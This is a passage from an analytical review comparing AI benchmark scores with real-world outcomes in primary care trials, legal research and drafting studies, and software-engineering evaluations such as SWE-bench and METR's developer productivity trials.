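| Fault in the plan | Academic physicians: original plans | Change with AI help | On-site physicians: original plans | Change with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
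| Any error | 63.4% | −15.8 points | 93.2% | −3.6 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 points | 90.5% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 points | 47.1% | −6.5 points |

All three improvements are statistically significant in the academics' ratings, but none are in the on-site physicians' ratings. The academics also preferred the revised plan much more often than the original, while the on-site physicians had no clear preference. But the sample was only 59 patients, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the on-site physicians' change in errors runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 6, so they may have seen a moderate improvement too. The researchers chose patients whose original plans the on-site physicians had rated as harmful, or whose ratings had changed sharply after revision, so the table is weak evidence about patients in general.

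Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academics valued this more highly than the on-site physicians did, perhaps because they knew more about the long-term risks. The physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the tablets, or thought that another complaint mattered more that day. The researchers had told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, so the academics may have been rewarding advice that didn't suit the clinic's priorities.

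As a check that didn't depend on either group's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After seeing the model's advice, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, and one was positive. Of the 49 adults who turned out to be anaemic, they ordered tests for 4 before the advice and 5 after it. This supports the on-site physicians' view that the advice did little good. But those physicians had ordered tests for only 4 of the 49, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard. The tests can't settle the argument about blood pressure, because that would require following patients for years.

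Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to compare each of the model's suggestions with the on-site physician's plan. About 53 per cent of the suggestions would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35 per cent would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Giving the model the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms improved its advice about tests, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the health worker's plan further from the physician's.

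A grader who reads only the record can judge whether a plan fits it, but can't notice a symptom the health worker never asked about, because neither version of the plan mentions it. A grader who has met the patient can notice, but may mark down a good plan for differing from their own. For the discharge task, a designer could have one pharmacist grade after talking to the patient and another grade from the file alone. If only the pharmacist using the file approves a plan for weekly blood tests, the other may have learned that the patient can't get to the clinic. The patient's potassium level a week later would be a further check that neither pharmacist controls.

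### Fewer errors on paper in Kenya

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o and reads the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. A green mark means the tool found no problem, and a yellow mark means there is advice to read. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then ignore it.

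*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half its clinicians access. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Treatment errors occurred in about 49 per cent of their visits, compared with about 57 per cent for clinicians without it.

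The benefit depended on how well the tool fitted the clinic's workflow. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could be chance. The tool responded slowly, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Some wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, too late for advice to be useful. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, coached its staff and showed each clinician how their record on red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so a benchmark of the model would not have measured the improvement.

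These results warrant caution, partly because OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Agreement between physicians who graded the same record was low, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. AI graders' ratings generally showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, showed a 21.5 per cent reduction in treatment errors. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they weren't feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39 per cent of patients.

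The most important limitation is that the physicians graded records. If AI Consult reminds a clinician to write down the patient's history, the record improves even when the clinician had already asked the questions. This could partly explain why errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32 per cent.

### Patients' health in the randomised trial

In the 2026 paper *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested almost the same tool by following patients after their visits. Their trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned the officers to work with or without the tool, which used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms,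 needing emergency care and coming to harm through a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The direction changed because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the comparison group. If more patients do badly at the clinics where the tool was common, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is.

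The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a substantial benefit or a slight harm. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, a very large effect. Their best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean about 2,000 fewer failures, a worthwhile gain if it is real. To detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions, they would have needed more than 100,000 patients.

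The records clearly improved. Six Kenyan family physicians helped grade records from 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. Agweyu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of better care as well as better documentation. But the software let officers copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a good recorded plan may not always reflect what the officer did. The researchers found no significant difference in several decisions examined separately, such as the use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

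A different explanation is that the advice was good but officers didn't use enough of it. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 72 per cent. If so, much of the benefit was lost between the advice and the decision, as it was among members of the public in Britain. However, the reviewers hadn't met the patients. In Nigeria, where physicians saw the patients themselves, a much smaller share of the model's suggestions matched the physicians' plans.

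### Tests on which AI systems outscore doctors

AI systems have done much better against doctors on written and simulated cases. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. The system replies to the user's last message in each conversation, and a grader marks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). This clearly improves on examination questions, because the criteria can cover plain language as well as medical facts.

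According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 and o3, both OpenAI models, scored higher than physicians who wrote their own replies. In tests with older models from September 2024, physicians had been able to improve the models' replies by editing them. GPT-4.1 also graded the replies, including its own. OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another, but it could still have favored its own style.

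OpenAI followed this in April 2026 with a benchmark of work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. *HealthBench Professional* covers advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and the grading criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who or what answered | Score |
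|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web, so time pressure doesn't explain their low score. But writing full replies to chat messages is a small part of most doctors' work. A doctor answering a colleague would often give two sentences and expect a follow-up question. If the criteria reward completeness, short answers lose marks even when they would have been enough. The physicians' low score on criteria that other physicians wrote suggests this may have happened.

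The benchmark also covers only work that clinicians already take to a chatbot, and OpenAI built both the benchmark and the top-scoring product, ChatGPT for Clinicians. The product scored about 11 points higher than the same model without it. The Decoder points out that it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the product and how much from how OpenAI built the benchmark.

Microsoft tested more of a doctor's work in its October 2026 study in *Science*, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80 per cent and the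 physicians in 47 per cent.

This test is much closer to diagnosis than a multiple-choice exam because it requires deciding what to ask next. The system also led on more typical emergency cases, so its advantage isn't confined to the hardest ones. Still, a generalist with a puzzling case would normally consult a specialist, so the 36 per cent probably understates what a hospital could achieve on the hardest cases. Real patients, unlike simulated ones, may also forget symptoms or refuse tests. Comparing the system with doctors doesn't show how much better doctors would do if they used it.

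### Whether better models would be enough

GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model would probably have given better advice in Britain and Kenya. Raman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much better advice alone would help the public. If a new model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, but people still passed on only 53 per cent of what they read, they would name a relevant condition 53 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the control group did without a chatbot.

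A newer model might also raise that 53 per cent by asking about missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Higher scores on HealthBench Professional or in Microsoft's study can't confirm this, because neither measures what a patient does next. Repeating the British experiment with a current model would test this more directly. The experiment paid its 1,298 participants less than £3,000 in total, so a developer could afford to run it before each major release.

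## Law: exam-style tests compared with legal practice

Legal tests, like medical ones, usually give the AI system facts that someone else has already gathered. For example, a tenant facing eviction might tell a lawyer that her landlord never fixed the heating and that she is two months behind on the rent. A bar-exam question would set out the lease, the dates and the eviction notice in one paragraph and ask whether she has a defence. In practice, the lawyer has to ask for the notice, see that it is undated, and find the text messages in which the tenant reported the broken heating. Whether the tenant should fight the eviction or accept money to leave depends partly on whether she has somewhere else to live. The lawyer then negotiates with the landlord's side and signs whatever goes to the court, taking responsibility for every statement in it. A clause-classification test, which might ask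 whether a sentence in a contract limits liability, does not cover any of these tasks.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, write that every legal benchmark they know of uses material that legal experts have already organized. This matters less when a lawyer uses the system, because the lawyer can organize the material. But about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. In an experiment that Lou and Shin cite, lay people and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts on a mock court website. The lay people were worse at reporting legally relevant details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated their claims lower overall.

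Lou and Shin also added typing errors or irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from a law-exam benchmark. Three small OpenAI models generally did worse on the altered questions, and their ranking changed. The models were old, and scenery is a crude substitute for what a confused client says, because the client may leave out the fact that decides the case.

### LegalBench

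LegalBench was an early attempt to have lawyers choose the test tasks. *LegalBench* (2022) presented a prototype. Its designers reasoned that lawyers were best placed to identify tasks that measure legal reasoning, and set up an open project for lawyers and computer scientists to build the benchmark together. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues published the full version in *LegalBench* (2023). Its 40 authors worked mainly at universities, many of them in law schools, so the tasks probably reflect legal teaching more than daily practice.

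In most of the tasks, the system analyses a supplied text, for example to spot a legal issue. AI systems now do this well. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* listed the top three as Claude Fable 5 (88.56 per cent), Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51) and Gemini 4 Argon (88.30). These scores are too close to give a law firm much help in choosing between the models.

### Research questions

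Tests of legal research are closer to practice because the system has to find the relevant law itself. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial research tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each tool retrieves documents from the company's database, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. The companies had advertised this method as a way to avoid hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce.

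The researchers assembled 202 questions, taking 40 word for word from LegalBench and bar-exam preparation material and writing or adapting the rest. They registered all the questions before testing the tools, so they couldn't select ones the tools got wrong. They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer's claim. Refusals and answers without proper sources counted as incomplete. A separate grader regraded 48 answers, and the two sets of grades agreed far better (kappa of 0.77) than those of the physicians who graded records in Kenya.

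| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate in the table, but Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to fewer than 40 per cent of the questions. About 45 per cent of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI. Across all the questions, GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often than any of the three tools.

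Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case as support for the opposite of what the Court had decided. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed such an error. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but this was true only in that the links led to real documents.

The study's first version caused a dispute over which Thomson Reuters product the researchers should have tested. They tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers and not on court decisions, so many of the questions were outside its range. Magesh and colleagues say that they had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool and that Thomson Reuters had refused. The company gave them access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical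 Law AI. LexisNexis released a new version of its own tool after the test and said that the company promised hallucination-free links, not perfection.

The error rates are for products from spring 2024, and the questions were not a random sample of what lawyers ask. A third of the questions concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, which are difficult topics. The tools were most accurate on questions that contained a false premise, so trick questions don't explain the results.

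### Research by lawyers and by AI

Magesh and colleagues didn't test any lawyers, so their study can't show whether lawyers would have made fewer mistakes. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, included lawyers in two reports in 2025. According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), the first used seven kinds of task derived from the work of large US law firms, such as summarising documents, marking up contracts and building a chronology. In many cases the AI tools matched or outperformed the lawyers and were much faster.

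The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, appeared in October 2025. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with model answers and the sources they expected. Another firm provided lawyers experienced in research, who had two weeks to answer the questions and could use anything except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50 per cent of the score, source quality 40 per cent, and clarity and suitability 10 per cent.

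The lawyers scored 69 per cent, and the four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the three specialist legal products, but its sources were weaker. Lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, especially where the answer depended on context or on combining the laws of several jurisdictions.

The AI products' lead of 5 to 9 points in the headline scores is smaller than some of the report's other figures imply. Vals AI says the products beat the lawyers on 75 per cent of questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost on the others by an average of 9. Those margins would give an overall lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), so they can't come from the same calculation as the headline scores.

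Some of the lead may also come from the marking. Lawyers wrote shorter answers, and Vals AI thinks they lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer, though a busy colleague might prefer a shorter answer. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, and each question named the jurisdiction to search, which a lawyer often has to work out.

Vendors could also withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from most of the first report after it was written, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor kept its results out of the second. The published scores therefore come only from companies willing to show them. Vals AI discloses that one or more of these companies are its customers.

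Newer models also do well on questions that need no client. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 contract law questions and then judged unlabelled answers. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Models have more difficulty helping a particular person. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes) reports on a November 2026 evaluation of 23 models by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures. The models explained the law better than they referred people to local services, and they met only 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria for referrals. Referrals matter because the tenant may need the address of a legal aid office more than an explanation of housing law.

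### Assignments with and without AI

A buyer also needs to know whether people do better work with a system than without it. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the comparison with two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources. They developed six assignments with working lawyers, including an email to a client, a legal memo and a contract. Each of 127 law students did two assignments with each tool and two without AI, in a random arrangement (Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

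LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the results from the preprint:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of six assignments | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Reduction in time, on five of six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 11 | 3 |

The journal version reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six assignments. A 37 per cent cut in time would by itself raise output per hour by only about 59 per cent, so the larger figures presumably also include the improvement in quality.

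Students who used Vincent AI submitted about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. If everyone finished, students used each tool on about 254 assignments, so even o1-preview's 11 hallucinations are a low rate compared with those Magesh and colleagues found. The studies may have counted hallucinations differently, and the students could also correct the AI's mistakes before handing in their work.

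Much of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, though o1-preview improved the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract among the assignments. Students have less experience than lawyers in spotting bad answers and may gain more from help with writing, so the effect on practising lawyers could be larger or smaller.

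### A whole client matter

Harvey, a company that sells AI systems to law firms, has built the test that most resembles an associate's assignment. For an earlier benchmark, Harvey based its tasks on time entries, the records lawyers keep of what they did for each client. Time entries are a good source because they describe the work lawyers actually did and show how long it took, although they leave out unbilled work.

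Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) introduced the newer benchmark, LAB, in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, with 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* gives a later total of 1,749 tasks, which also covers in-house contracting. Practising lawyers started from real client matters and divided them into the tasks a partner would give an associate. The instructions average only 50 words, and the system has to work out which of the supplied files matter.

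In one task, the system reviews documents for the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. It has to find every contract that the change of ownership would affect and write a memo for the company's board. The documents include eight important contracts and others that may not be relevant. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine planted problems, and the memo must meet all 57 to pass. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report with eight of ten risks is not 80 per cent useful, because a missing risk could change the price or delay the deal.

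That standard is reasonable for a missed risk, but the criteria can also cover formatting, and a partner can correct a heading in seconds. Small failure rates also add up, as in OfficeTown. A system that met each of the 57 criteria 98 per cent of the time would pass only 32 per cent of such tasks if its failures were unrelated. In Harvey's first results, from May 2026, leading models passed fewer than 10 per cent of tasks (Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*). The current best models had not yet been released.

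Harvey designed the benchmark and uses it to evaluate its own products, so it could gain from tasks that suit them. Harvey also says a system that generates documents and scenarios helped it produce so many tasks, and generated files may be tidier than those in a real deal. Artificial Analysis, an outside company, runs models on 120 private tasks (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). Keeping the tasks private reduces the risk that models have seen them, but Harvey wrote those tasks too.

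### From question to finished document

The results look worse as the work gets closer to a finished document, but the scoring changes at the same time.

| What the system does | Result |
|---|---|
| Analyses a supplied text (LegalBench) | 88.56% correct, best model, October 2026 |
| Answers a contract law question | Preferred to a professor's answer in 75% of comparisons, 2026 |
| Answers a research question with sources (Vals AI) | 74–78%, against 69% for lawyers, 2025 |
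| Produces a document from a client's files (Harvey) | Under 10% of tasks with every criterion met, May 2026 |

Thomson Reuters (2026), another vendor, had experienced attorneys review its own product's work on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer an average of six hours each. They judged the work stronger than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40 per cent of the tasks. That is about four times Harvey's figure, although both sets of tasks seem to require long, careful work. Different scoring may explain part of the gap, but the tasks and systems also differ, so the two results can't show how much. A firm could find out by having its own partners mark the same documents using both scoring methods.

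### Invented citations in court

Court records show one kind of AI failure in legal practice. Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Langham (2026) counts 11 American cases in it from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from roughly the first seven months of 2026. By October the worldwide total was 2,203, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

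These cases show that invented citations get past lawyers and into court, which no benchmark could show, but they don't show how often this happens. The number of cases can rise while the error rate falls. Suppose people file 1,000 documents written with AI in one year and 10 per cent contain an invented case, then file 10,000 the next year and 3 per cent do. The number of bad filings rises from 100 to 300. Judges and opponents may also have started checking more carefully, which would increase the number of invented citations found.

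The database also misses many incidents, including errors that nobody noticed or that no court discussed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the legal databases.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Ninety per cent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, and ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool. Small firms may appear so often because they are more careless or because they file more of the documents that courts check. ChatGPT may appear so often because it invents more cases or because more lawyers use it. The database also had 160 American cases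 involving people without lawyers, but nobody knows how many such people used AI without trouble.

Other data can partly substitute for a count of all filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports on a study of 4.5 million federal civil lawsuits. The share in which plaintiffs represented themselves rose from a steady rate of about 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025, and about one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. Dividing the database's cases by an estimate of AI-written filings in the same courts would give a rough rate, though it would still miss undetected errors.

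For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight versions of ChatGPT's models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or mismatched, compared with 1.23 per cent from the best GPT-4o release and 6.57 per cent from GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were unrelated, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one bad citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74 per cent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Nobody had checked these drafts, so the rates don't show how many errors reach a court.

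Liu and colleagues also used court records to design a test. They sorted the errors that judges had complained about into five types, such as nonexistent cases and altered quotations, and planted them in excerpts from real briefs. A GPT-5 system with search tools found 84.4 per cent of the planted errors, but only 52.8 per cent of the wrong page references. Judging from its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, about three in five of its warnings were wrong, so a court clerk using it would spend much of their time checking correct citations.

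### What a trial in live practice would need

None of the legal studies above followed clients to the end of a case, whereas the randomised trial in Kenya followed patients after their visits. Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned the tools, as the Kenyan researchers did, but to students working on set assignments. The court records concern real clients but have no comparison group. The evidence that AI helps people produce better legal documents is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps their clients.

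A legal aid office could run a closer equivalent by giving a tool to a random half of its lawyers and recording how many tenants kept their homes. The office would have to protect confidential conversations, and many cases would end in private settlements. Cases can also take years, and faster drafting may not shorten them much. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that judges, lawyers and clients can only make decisions so quickly.

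Win rates are also usually harder to interpret in law than recovery rates are in medicine, because a tenant wins only when a landlord loses. If both sides start using better tools, tenants may win no more often than before, even though every document has improved. The office should therefore also record how many people it helps, how long each case takes a lawyer and how often a court rejects a filing, since these can improve whatever the other side does.

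## Software and other engineering: passing tests compared with usable work

Software is easier to test than medicine or law because a computer can run the result. Running a program shows immediately whether it rejects an impossible date, whereas judging medical or legal work can mean waiting for a patient to recover or a court to rule. But working code can still be hard for other programmers to read and change later. Engineers who design bridges or machine parts also hand their work to people who must build from it.

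### How tests score a code change

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks selected from SWE-bench. For each task, the benchmark software applies the AI system's patch to the project's code and runs two sets of tests, according to Epoch AI. The first set failed on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the problem. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

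Suppose a travel site accepts a return date earlier than the departure date. The programmer who fixed this bug added a test that enters such dates and checks for an error message. An AI system's patch passes if the message appears, even if the system copied the check into five files. A colleague who changes the rule next year will have to find and update all five copies. Hua and colleagues list this kind of long-term maintenance among the parts of the job that the score doesn't cover.

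The tests can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated by leaked tasks and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the successor's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An AI-assisted review judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests failed correct patches because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete patches passed.

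If no system could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be between 66 and 73 per cent. The best system scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed some broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were weak or because it had seen the original fix. Gains at that level may reflect faults in the benchmark more than programming skill.

### A trial with experienced developers

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools made programmers faster at their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

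Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted their work to the project as usual and reported the time they spent, including time on any corrections a reviewer asked for. The review made it hard to save time by submitting poor code.

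Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. For a task that takes two hours without AI, they had expected to save about 29 minutes. Afterwards they believed they had saved about 24 minutes, but they had lost about 23. Experts in economics and machine learning were even less accurate, predicting that AI would reduce the time by 39 and 38 per cent respectively. Evaluation designers who ask practitioners whether a tool saves them time should therefore also measure how long the work takes.

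Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found that developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well. The developers said the tools made no use of important tacit knowledge about the project. Unfamiliarity with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount. All these comparisons divide a small trial into smaller groups, so they are suggestive at best.

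### Code that passed tests but needed repair

The slowdown is surprising because, at the time of the trial, the best models could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's *Research Update* (2025) offers a partial explanation. The researchers gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the original programmer's tests in 38 per cent of attempts. The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts, each at a different task, and found that none could be merged (added to the project's code) without substantial further work.

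Only four of the 15 attempts passed the tests, so the evidence about passing code is limited. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four attempts, compared with 42 minutes across all 15. The original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

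By those estimates, a developer who started from the agent's draft would finish in little more than half the time, yet the developers in the trial took longer with AI. Some of the difference may be because they worked alongside the tools instead of repairing finished drafts. The estimates may also be too low, because the researchers could compare the draft with the original solution, while a developer would have to find the faults without it. METR calls the estimates very rough, and its own staff reviewed the drafts instead of the projects' maintainers.

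### What maintainers would merge

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written each change, and paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly.

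The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. They were either stricter than the original reviewers or judged differently. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 per cent, because its changes were accepted half as often as the human-written ones.

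After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, so leaving out the human-written changes would have made the models look considerably worse.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others that passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. The reasons for rejection also show progress that isn't visible in the acceptance rate. Claude Opus 4 did little better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at getting changes accepted, but more of its rejected changes had only code quality problems, whereas the earlier model's more often failed the tests.

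The result applies to a first draft, because the AI systems had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and their decisions didn't affect a live project. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems.

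### When developers will not work without AI

METR began a second trial of developer speed in August 2025, with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who between them did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
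| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer estimates are compatible with AI making no difference. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer wrote of avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

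An invented example shows how withholding tasks from a trial can lower the saving it measures. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20 per cent. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 13 with AI, and the trial measures a saving of about 7 per cent.

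Other problems had less predictable effects. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 6 per cent from METR's data. The estimate rises to 20 per cent when the author fills in the missing developers and tasks using deliberately generous assumptions. The author doesn't present the higher figure as a best guess, but it shows that the people and tasks missing from the trial could affect the estimate more than those included.

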